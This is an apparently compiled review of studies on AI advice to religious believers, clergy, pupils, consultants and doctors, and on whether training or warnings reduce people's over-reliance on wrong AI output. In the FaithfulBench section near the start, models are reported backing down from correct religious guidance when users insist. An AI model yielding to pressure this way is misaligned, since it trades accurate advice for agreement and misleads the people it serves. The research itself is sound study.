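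### When the chatbot doesn't know the user's faith

Religious advice can be poor even when it contains no false statement. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice is consistent with the user's tradition. The researchers wrote 555 dilemmas from eight traditions (seven religious and one secular, for comparison) and gave them to five recent models. In one version, the user did not mention a faith. In another, a single line identified the user as a practising member of the tradition, and in a third, the model received a one-page guide to counselling such a person. After the first answer, the user pushed for a more convenient one. Two LLMs then scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse).

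For Sunni and Catholic dilemmas, the average score after the push was −0.03 when the models were not told the user's faith, +0.40 with the one-line statement and +0.71 with the guide. Kadous and colleagues suggest that models use the assumptions of secular counselling by default. In one case, a new employee's weekly meeting clashed with Friday prayers. A model called Inkling correctly explained that attending the prayers is an obligation, then told him that "only you can decide" whether to put it off.

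Stating one's faith thus seems to be an easy and useful habit to teach believers, though it doesn't always stop the models from yielding to pressure. Among conversations that began with a correct answer, the models backed down at least partly in 17% of those where the user's faith was known, compared with 21% where it was not. Plain insistence was the most effective form of pressure, so a user who keeps arguing until the chatbot agrees has learned little about the tradition.

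The scoring depends on a debatable assumption about what the user needs. In a Catholic case, a user had to decide whether to consent to assisted dying for a terminally ill father. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained the Church's objection and recommended palliative care. When the user asked it to set religion aside, it did, and its score fell from +1 to −1. People would disagree about whether it had counselled the user badly or simply answered the question. No human raters scored the full set of conversations, and one of the two LLM judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also among the five models tested. The study measured only what the models wrote, and no believers took part as users.

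### What clergy and believers report

Estimates of how many American pastors use AI vary widely. In a phone survey of 1,003 Protestant pastors in September 2025, Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 42% used AI for ministry, including 10% who used it regularly. Barna's *New Research* reports 87% from an online survey of 442 pastors three months later. Part of the gap comes from how the surveys measured use. Lifeway asked pastors to choose one description of their use, while Barna counted particular tasks, including graphic design (37%) and administration (34%). A pastor who once made a poster with AI might count as a user in Barna's survey but choose "waiting to see better examples" in Lifeway's. Pastors who answer online surveys may also be more comfortable with technology.

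Barna's figures are lower for tasks closer to religious advice. About 36% of the pastors used AI to research biblical or theological topics, and 24% used it to write or edit sermons. In Lifeway's survey, 84% agreed that users must assume AI-generated content contains errors and edit it accordingly, and 81% agreed that it is hard to ensure AI tools use only reliable sources. Neither survey tested whether pastors find the errors.

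Believers trust AI more than pastors do. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) found that 48% of practising American Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, compared with 12% of pastors. Among the practising Christians, 34% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's and 60% disagreed, while 83% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture. Barna conducts this research in partnership with Gloo, which sells technology to churches and so has an interest in showing that they need better tools.

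Stated trust in AI is a weak guide to behaviour here too. Believers may seldom act on the trust they express, since another Barna article reports that practising Christians ask AI about faith much less often than about everyday tasks.

Experiments on religious advice are rare. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes one in which participants read 30 factual, emotional and moral situations in Spanish and chose whom to consult: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. This design can show when people prefer a chatbot to a priest, but not whether they would recognise bad advice from either.

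In the design study *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one participant feared that debating with an AI "may position the system between the user and God", a concern that accurate quotations would not address. Another worried that small shifts in AI-generated content could change the direction of a person's prayer.

### Training for muftis and clergy

The most prominent initiative for muftis is a conference on the theme *The Making of the Competent Mufti in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which the General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide scheduled in Cairo for 12–13 August 2025. *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ayyad, 2025), by Egypt's Grand Mufti, lists several projects connected with the conference, including a charter on fatwas and AI, a Digital Fatwa Innovation Lab, and an international fellowship to give young scholars the skills they need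 in a digital world. The article appeared in July, before the conference, so these projects are best treated as announcements.

Neither Ayyad's article nor the conference announcement includes a curriculum or a plan to measure what participants learn. A fellowship could make scholars use AI more, trust it less or get better at finding its mistakes, and attendance figures would not show which of these had happened. Al-Sharif's guidelines call for a critical review of every output but include no way of checking whether muftis manage it. Pimentel's account of the Qom partnership contains no measure of how the seminary's scholars use AI.

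Some Christians also want instruction. Christianity Daily reports that about a third of practising Christians in the United States would welcome guidance from their pastors on new technology, but only 12% of pastors feel comfortable teaching about AI. The survey measured demand and provides no evidence about what such lessons would achieve.

The accuracy tests suggest some things a course could teach. Muftis could practise looking up every cited hadith in the named collection, asking for each school's position separately, and rewriting questions that assume their own answer. Lay believers could learn to state their tradition and ask for a reference they can check. Each habit addresses a weakness that researchers have found in the models, but these findings do not yet show that teaching the habits would improve anyone's decisions.

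### Scoring advice when scholars disagree

Much of the evidence on training comes from doctors, and some of it may not apply to muftis. Two muftis who give opposite rulings on music may both be following recognised authorities, whereas missing a fracture is a mistake in any school of medicine. Treatment decisions can also have several defensible answers, as in the management trial with GPT-4. But doctors can learn from their patients' later health, while no later event shows a mufti that a ruling on prayer was mistaken.

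A patient who rejects a correct diagnosis because it came from software is under-relying on the software. But a believer who rejects a chatbot's correct statement of Islamic law and goes to a mufti may want a ruling from someone who knows the circumstances and is answerable for it, which Dar al-Ifta says software cannot provide. A test that counted this choice as an error would take a side in a religious dispute. In *Fatwā and AI*, a literature review, Ahmed (2024) favours a partnership in which AI adds speed and reach but a mufti still judges what suits each situation. A test that rewarded accepting AI rulings outright would not measure that kind of partnership.

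Kadous and colleagues' work on Protestantism shows how a test can mislead when it ignores disagreement between denominations. They first used a single guide to test models on dilemmas from six denominational families. The models averaged +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas and +0.32 on Methodist ones, because the test was measuring how closely each denomination resembled the guide. The researchers then answered 50 pastoral questions separately from the texts of each of seven Protestant traditions. The practical advice was the same on 78% of the questions, differed in emphasis on 6% and differed in substance on 16%. They kept 36 of the questions on which the advice was the same. This makes the score fair but leaves out disputed subjects, such as oaths and the use of force, on which a believer may most want advice.

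Gaben and colleagues keep more of the disputed questions by narrowing them. For example, they ask for the stronger view in the Shafi'i school on whether a woman may act as an agent in her husband's divorce from another wife, rather than simply whether she may. Where several answers are valid, the answer key lists all of them. Even experts make mistakes in such keys. The team reviewed 462 suspicious questions and corrected 112, including 12 multiple-choice questions that had the wrong option marked as correct. A test of muftis would need the same review, or it might penalise the scholars who know most.

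The same approach works for an AI draft of a fatwa if examiners divide it into separate claims.

| Claim in the draft | How to check it | Effect of legitimate disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from the Quran or a hadith | Look for it in the Quran or the named collection | None, for whether the text is there |
| A named scholar's verdict that a hadith is reliable | Look it up in that scholar's work | Little, because the claim is about one scholar |
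| A ruling attributed to a school | Check the school's recognised works | Some, so the key must include accepted minority views |
| "All scholars agree" | Look for recognised dissent | Some, because experts must first settle whose dissent counts |
| The ruling for this questioner | Ask scholars from several schools whether it is defensible | Large, so it should not count as simply right or wrong |

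*HalluScoring 2026* (2026) describes IslamicEval 2025, a competition in which software systems had to detect invented Quran verses and hadiths and correct them using authoritative sources. Similar material could serve as seeded errors in a test of people.

Suppose a mufti reviews drafts that contain 30 true and 10 false checkable claims. The mufti accepts 27 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones, which gives a d' of about 1.5. If, after a course, the mufti still accepts 27 true claims but only 1 false one, d' rises to about 2.6. A colleague from another school could issue the opposite ruling and get the same score, because the test measures how well each of them checked the drafts.

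## Do short lessons and warnings about AI improve reliance?

A course improves muftis' discrimination if it helps them catch more false claims without rejecting more true ones. Researchers have looked for the same improvement after a four-minute text, a two-hour workshop and a one-sentence warning, all much shorter than the 20-hour course that one trial gave to doctors. They tested school pupils, students, management consultants and people recruited online, so the results apply only indirectly to judges and religious scholars.

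The results are mixed. Two warnings reduced acceptance of wrong advice on an easy task, but a third experiment found little effect. A text about ChatGPT mainly made pupils reject right answers more often. Consultants given GPT-4 and a short overview of it did worse on one task than those given GPT-4 alone.

### Lessons with and without practice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a text about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 pupils to read the full text, which explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of hallucinations and other failures, and gave tips on prompts and sensible use. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. On average, pupils spent 4.3 minutes on the full text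 and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles written for the seventh and eighth grades. Each puzzle had a real GPT-4o answer below it, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils could use that answer or pick their own from a list.

Across both groups, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The rate was 48.7% after the full text and 55.9% after the introduction, but with so few pupils, this difference could easily be chance. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Pupils who had read the full text also ignored 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a larger and statistically significant difference. If both average effects are accurate, the full text led pupils to reject about two and a half additional right answers for every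 additional wrong answer they rejected.

Pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times in total, but solved the puzzle themselves in only 22 of those cases.

The experiment's design may exaggerate the harm. When a pupil declined ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options to stop pupils from declining automatically. A pupil who declined a right answer to work it out, and then arrived at the same answer, could no longer choose it. If the text encouraged that kind of checking, the researchers counted some of it as under-reliance.

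Pupils who spent longer deciding about wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, and the same was true of right answers. The full text did not make pupils take longer on average.

Puppart and Aru had reason to expect a better result. They cite Horowitz and Kahn, who found that people who knew more about AI showed less over-reliance and less under-reliance. They also cite Jacobs and colleagues, who found that clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were about seven times as likely as "extremely familiar" ones to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. This result measures agreement with the AI, so it does not show which clinicians chose better. In both studies, people who knew more about AI may also have differed in other ways, such as their education.

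Experiments that taught people something are more informative. Puppart and Aru report that Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text, and that Bo and colleagues did so with reminders to verify the AI's output. Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from an LLM.

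A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The pupils were typically 13 to 15 years old. Those in the workshop learned how LLMs produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed common faults in the answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked follow-up questions if necessary.

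Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems that had not appeared in the workshop. The researchers suggested one prompt for each problem. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, which tended to produce poor answers, but the pupils did not know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and then had to judge the chatbot's answer.

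| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for complete prompts. Pupils who took the workshop were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, as their verdicts depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. This is the study's best evidence that pupils could tell good advice from bad. For the prompts themselves, average d' was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that was not significant.

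The workshop may also have reduced the harm from rejecting a complete prompt. When untrained pupils replaced such a prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4.3 points lower than when they accepted it. Pupils from the workshop showed no such loss. Untrained pupils apparently did not know what a good prompt had to contain, so rewriting one often made it worse.

The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to their timetables. Both groups came from the same school and had similar attitudes to AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure ability in science. A stronger class or a better teacher could explain a gap of one point in 20, though less easily a doubling of follow-up questions. The statistical tests also treated classmates as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

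These two studies don't show how much the practice contributed to the workshop's better results, because the workshop was also about 25 times as long as the Estonian text, taught younger pupils, and was followed by a different kind of test.

### Consultants who received an overview of GPT-4

In May and June 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants had good reason to try hard because full participation counted towards their annual bonus and the top 20% received special recognition. The researchers gave 373 of them a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. These consultants had up to an hour to read interviews and financial data from a clothing company and tell its chief executive which of three brands to invest in to increase revenue. Only one brand was correct.

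Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants working without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short training overview. The study it describes first appeared as a working paper in 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026.

The published results therefore confirm that the group with the overview did worst. It is fairly certain that access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy on this task. The further loss of about 11 points in the group with the overview is less certain and could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 points if the three groups were of similar size.

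MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". This explains why both groups with GPT-4 did worse than the group without it, but not why the overview lowered performance further. A lesson in how to use a tool may also make people more confident in it. The Aalto study of overconfidence is consistent with this, since participants who rated their AI literacy more highly judged their own performance less accurately.

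This task cannot show whether the training overview made consultants worse at telling GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. Each consultant made only one recommendation, on a question that GPT-4 usually got wrong, so anything that made them more willing to accept its answers would lower their scores. On a task that GPT-4 does well, the same willingness could raise scores. A training overview can get people to use a tool more without enabling them to tell when to ignore it.

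### Warnings and calls for distrust

A warning takes seconds to read, and developers can add one to a tool without arranging a class. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

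The first experiment tested how to word the warning. Some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the three groups followed it in 13%, 20% and 29% of cases, respectively. The clearest difference was between the first and last groups, and it emerged in the second half of the AI phase. When the AI was right, the groups did equally well, so the warning reduced over-reliance with no sign of increasing under-reliance.

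The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate, guessing 22.3% on average against a true rate of 16.7%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often a tool errs is evidently not enough for people to recognize its individual mistakes.

The second experiment used a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the message followed wrong advice in about 17% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who did not.

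The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who worked without AI throughout. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Participants misclassified the critical samples 32% of the time with a warning and 35% without one, compared with 4% for the group without AI. Across the second and third experiments combined, the rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without, a useful reduction, though most of the errors remained.

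Wrong advice also affected people after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, error rates on the critical samples were 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for the group that never had AI. Only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the group without AI, so Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, so the support for this conclusion is weak.

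*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger message urging people to be sceptical. In four small experiments with 131 participants in total, people sorted images first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others decided whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. The AI was right about 80% of the time overall, but in the middle of the session its accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 45%.

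The researchers told a randomly chosen group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They added that some of its errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition could help find the others. The comparison group read that the AI was very good at the task, though it might make some errors, and that they should use it.

The call for distrust barely changed how often participants accepted advice. Those who received it accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, against 46.0% and 85.9% in the comparison group. Right advice also improved their image sorting, relative to sorting alone, slightly less than it did for the comparison group. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit the researchers had expected.

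Overall, the two groups did no better by reviewing the advice than they would have by accepting all of it. Together they classified 79.3% of the images correctly, and accepting every recommendation would have given 79.7%.

The results may differ from those of the first two warning experiments partly because the comparison groups differed. Peters and Scharlau mentioned possible errors to everyone, so they measured the effect of urging distrust on top of a mild warning. Vicente and Matute's comparison groups read nothing about errors. Telling people for the first time that the AI can be wrong may help them more than a stronger second warning. Paderborn University reports that Peters considers the findings relevant to the disclaimers people read before using chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users have usually seen these disclaimers many times.

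### What people report after a lesson

After a lesson, people may feel they have learned more than their decisions show. The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt better informed than the comparison group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they handled its answers no better. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, which the text also covered.

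In the French study, questionnaires about AI and about pupils' awareness of their own thinking barely predicted the final score (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). Teachers would have learned almost nothing from them about which pupils used the chatbot well.

Stated intentions have the same weakness. A lesson on health chatbots might increase the share of patients who say they will consult a doctor before acting on an answer. But saying so is easy, and patients who have just sat through the lesson know which reply the teacher hopes for. Seeing a doctor when they are ill at night takes time and perhaps money. Even patients who keep their word may consult the doctor about harmless answers and overlook a dangerous one that sounds reassuring. An intention to be careful applies to all advice alike, so at best it measures how readily people accept advice. To measure whether they can tell right answers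 from wrong ones, a study has to give them particular answers to judge.

Peters and Scharlau found that participants who said they trusted the AI more gained more from its right advice and lost more from its wrong advice. Lowering their trust would probably reduce both the gain and the loss.

### When suspicion becomes discrimination

The table compares the groups on discrimination (d') and readiness to accept (c), calculated from the average acceptance rates in each study. A less negative c means people set a higher bar for accepting advice. The figures for Vicente and Matute compare the samples on which the AI was wrong with samples that had the opposite 60:40 mix, on which it was right. Scores are comparable only within an experiment, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

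| Experiment | Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| | Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Vicente and Matute, first | "20% wrong" | 93% | 13% | 2.60 | −0.17 |
| | No information | 95% | 29% | 2.20 | −0.55 |
| Vicente and Matute, second | General warning | 94% | 17% | 2.51 | −0.30 |
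| | No warning | 94% | 29.5% | 2.09 | −0.51 |
| Vicente and Matute, third | General warning | 95% | 32% | 2.11 | −0.59 |
| | No warning | 97% | 35% | 2.27 | −0.75 |
| Peters and Scharlau | Call for distrust | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |
| | Neutral instructions | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |

Every lesson or warning in the table shifted c towards rejecting advice, though only slightly in Peters and Scharlau's experiments. Discrimination rose clearly in only two of the five comparisons, Vicente and Matute's first and second experiments. It barely changed in Peters and Scharlau's experiments and was slightly lower with the warning in Vicente and Matute's third. It fell by half in the Estonian experiment, but that estimate is very uncertain because the experiment had only 36 pupils. The table omits the French workshop because the researchers recorded acceptance of prompts, not of advice,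 and the consultants' task because it offered no comparable correct advice.

The most likely reason for the difference is that some participants could check the advice more easily than others. Those who doubted a diagnosis in Vicente and Matute's experiments could look at the cells again, and people working without AI classified the critical samples correctly 96% of the time. Estonian pupils who doubted ChatGPT's answer had to solve a puzzle that most pupils got wrong without help. Many of Peters and Scharlau's participants also had little knowledge of their own to help them check the AI's answer about an unfamiliar shape or a realistic face.

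Even people who can check an AI's advice sometimes follow it when it is wrong. The third warning experiment used the same easy task, and about 85% of the participants who saw the warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. They still followed a third of its wrong advice. Some may have noticed the errors late, or noticed them but assumed that the AI knew better.

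For a judge's clerk, checking whether a cited case exists is like counting cells, because it is quick and gives a definite result. A warning that AI tools invent cases could therefore help the clerk tell real citations from invented ones, if it prompts the clerk to look them up. Deciding whether a draft gives the right weight to conflicting testimony is more like the puzzles, and a general warning might only make the clerk reject good drafts along with bad ones. The same difference exists for a mufti between looking up a hadith in a named collection and judging whether a ruling suits the questioner.

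Teaching people to act on their doubts about AI may matter more than raising those doubts. Clerc and colleagues suggest that their workshop mainly helped pupils to act on signs of a problem, by rewriting the prompt or asking a further question, more than to notice them. Two days later, the pupils who had attended still accepted about half of the incomplete prompts, and asked no follow-up question in about four in ten of those cases.

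## Does longer training protect doctors from wrong AI advice?

Doctors in two linked trials in Pakistan had at least ten hours of training, compared with the two hours French pupils had to learn how to question a chatbot. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran both trials between December 2024 and August 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first tested whether trained doctors diagnose better when they can consult the model, and the second what happens when its advice contains serious errors. Every doctor had taken a course, so neither trial compared trained doctors with untrained ones.

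### Trained doctors with and without GPT-4o

*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the first trial's registration, describes a course of at least 10 hours on using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the answers. LUMS says the course lasted 20 hours and adds that the doctors learned to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. Both figures can be right, since 10 hours was the minimum required to take part.

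*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned 60 doctors, of whom 58 finished, to work with or without GPT-4o. Each had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. The comparison group could use PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource except an LLM, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial records. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps.

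Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those without it averaged 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

Goh and colleagues' American physicians, who had no training in prompting, gained only about 2 points from GPT-4. The Pakistani doctors may have gained more because they had more room to improve, rather than because of the course. Doctors with AI reached similar scores in the two trials, a mean of 71.4% in Pakistan and a median of 76% in the United States, while doctors without AI scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. This is only a rough comparison, because the trials also used different models.

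GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it (interval 5.5 to 17.5), so even trained doctors did not get the full benefit of the model. LUMS reports that doctors outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases, and quotes Qazi as saying that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. If so, the doctors had knowledge that could help them decide when to overrule it. Some of the 31% is probably luck, though, because a doctor who scores lower on average will still score higher on some cases.

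The trial measured how much access to GPT-4o helps doctors who have already learned to use it. It did not test the researchers' conclusion that there is a "critical need for AI education", because the doctors who scored 42.6% had met the same training requirement as the others.

### Seeded errors in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the second trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left all six unchanged for the other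 half.

MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's official record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order to keep doctors from spotting a pattern. The doctors didn't have to read the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

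| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −18.9 to −9.1) |
| Top-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

The first interval comes from the published paper and the second from the preprint, which also gave a slightly wider interval for the reasoning score (−19.7 to −8.3). Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

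The two scores overlap heavily. According to MedPath, doctors earned 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one. Each plausible diagnosis, correct finding and useful next step earned at most 1 point. If each of the three diagnoses carried one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum was 30 points, and the top diagnosis made up 60% of it. The top-choice score averages full, half and zero marks, so 76.1% does not mean that doctors got 76.1% of the cases right.

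An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), allotted only 2 points to the best top diagnosis, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption. The new weights make the main score much more sensitive to one misleading diagnosis. The researchers seem to have changed the weights before they had all the results, because the record with the new weights still listed the trial as recruiting.

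The scores also average over all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the whole loss came from the flawed ones, at about 28 points per case (2 × 14.0). The roughly 30% of doctors who did not consult ChatGPT could not have been misled by it, so the loss among those who did would be about 40 points per flawed case (28 ÷ 0.7). These estimates are rough, because a doctor who noticed an error in one case may have rejected sound advice in the next, which would spread the loss across all six.

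Some of the loss may also reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from the errors. The comparison group had sound advice in every case, so the other group might have scored lower even with no advice at all in the three flawed cases. A third group working without GPT-4o would have separated the two effects. McKnight's Senior Living describes a trial of 457 clinicians that did measure unaided performance. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, rose by 2.9 points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. Harm therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the 14.2-point gap between the two models. The share may be smaller in the Pakistani trial if its doctors depended more on good advice, as the large gain in the first trial suggests.

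### Did the course protect the doctors at all?

After twenty hours of training, including lessons in critical evaluation, doctors were still vulnerable to AI errors that the researchers had designed so that doctors could catch them. Hospitals therefore should not rely on such a course alone as a safeguard.

The trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm, because that depends on how much the same errors would have affected untrained doctors. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only 7, it doubled the loss, perhaps by making doctors more comfortable with the tool.

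Doctors who complete 20 hours of AI training are likely to be more interested in AI than their colleagues, so they may know its faults better or be more inclined to believe it. Comparing them with doctors who never signed up would therefore be misleading. A fair test would have to assign doctors to the course at random.

Other experiments cannot fill the gap because their results vary too widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when an LLM gave bad advice with a convincing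 explanation. The Pakistani result falls between these, and differences in the task, the tool and the scoring could easily hide any effect of a course.

Both experiments suggest that clinical experience offers some protection. A doctor who has seen many patients with a disease may notice that a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit, even without knowing how an LLM produces text.

### Is the problem AI, or wrong information of any kind?

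In a published reply to the second trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong AI advice affects doctors much as any other wrong information does, and that being equally sceptical of all AI advice is the wrong remedy.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), the trial's protocol, gives the aim as measuring automation bias. But all the doctors received their advice from GPT-4o, so the trial cannot show whether they followed wrong advice because it came from an AI or would have accepted the same wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague or in a referral letter. Researchers could test this by giving every doctor the same text and changing only its stated source.

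Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. In Klingbeil and colleagues' study, lay participants followed advice too readily just because it came from an AI. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, participants gave more weight to an algorithm than to a judge when predicting offences, but not when sentencing. The reply's explanation is therefore plausible but untested.

If it is correct, lessons about how LLMs work may help less than practice in checking any suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results. The AI's errors would still matter just as much, because a fault in a widely used model can mislead many doctors in the same way, while a wrong referral letter misleads only the few who read it.

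The argument against uniform scepticism has more support. Doctors in the first trial gained 27.5 points from access to GPT-4o, and the model alone did even better. A course that made them more likely to reject advice, whether right or wrong, would probably have reduced that gain. The second trial makes scepticism look more useful than it would be in most clinics, because the advice was wrong in half of the cases in one group. Most doctors in that trial chose to consult the AI, so the course does not appear to have taught them to dismiss it altogether.

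In another experiment, acceptance of right and wrong advice rose together. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with an LLM. Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to right advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation that supported it, compared with 34% without one. But physicians whose first answer was right rejected only 35% of wrong advice when it came with such a citation, compared with 92% without one. Telling these physicians to distrust citations might help them reject wrong advice, but would probably also lead them to reject more right advice.

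*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) examines an alternative to uniform scepticism called "trust calibration", which means adjusting physicians' trust to match how reliable the AI is. This should prevent doctors from dismissing a good tool or depending on a poor one. However, Vicente and Matute's first experiment suggested that knowing a tool's error rate may not help doctors spot its individual mistakes.

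Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy that does not depend on a longer course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they changed how trained doctors encountered the advice.

### Trials that randomly assign the training

A few studies compare clinicians or students with and without AI training, but the courses were much shorter and the studies had other weaknesses.

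Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, ran the largest of these trials, with 192 doctors in China. They randomly assigned the doctors to five minutes of training in either using ChatGPT or searching the medical literature. Both groups answered the same questions on childhood asthma before the training, without help, and again afterwards. On the second attempt, the ChatGPT group scored an average of 72 out of 100, compared with 50 for the literature-search group.

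But only the doctors trained in ChatGPT used it in the second test. The 22-point difference therefore combines the effects of five minutes' training and the tool itself, and the tool could account for most of it. An untrained group with access to ChatGPT would have shown how much the training added.

The training group's use of ChatGPT also rose from 6.3% before the trial to 62% in the two weeks after it, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The most common uses included paperwork, literature searches, translation and writing theses. A short lesson may be enough to start doctors using an LLM, but greater use does not show that they can recognise its errors. The training group also rated ChatGPT as more reliable than the other group did, but this rating measures trust.

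*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* has the same problem and also lacks a comparison group. It reports that 326 physicians made better decisions in written cases after a tailored course, but they could use GPT-4 only in the second test. According to the study, the participants were probably more motivated to use AI than other physicians who had registered.

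The cleanest test of training is a much smaller study of dental students. In *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 students to an hour of training or a five-minute video about the cases. Both groups then used the same AI tool to predict, from X-rays and patient details, whether removing deep decay would expose the pulp, the soft tissue inside a tooth. Each student judged 292 teeth, and the researchers knew what had happened to each one during treatment.

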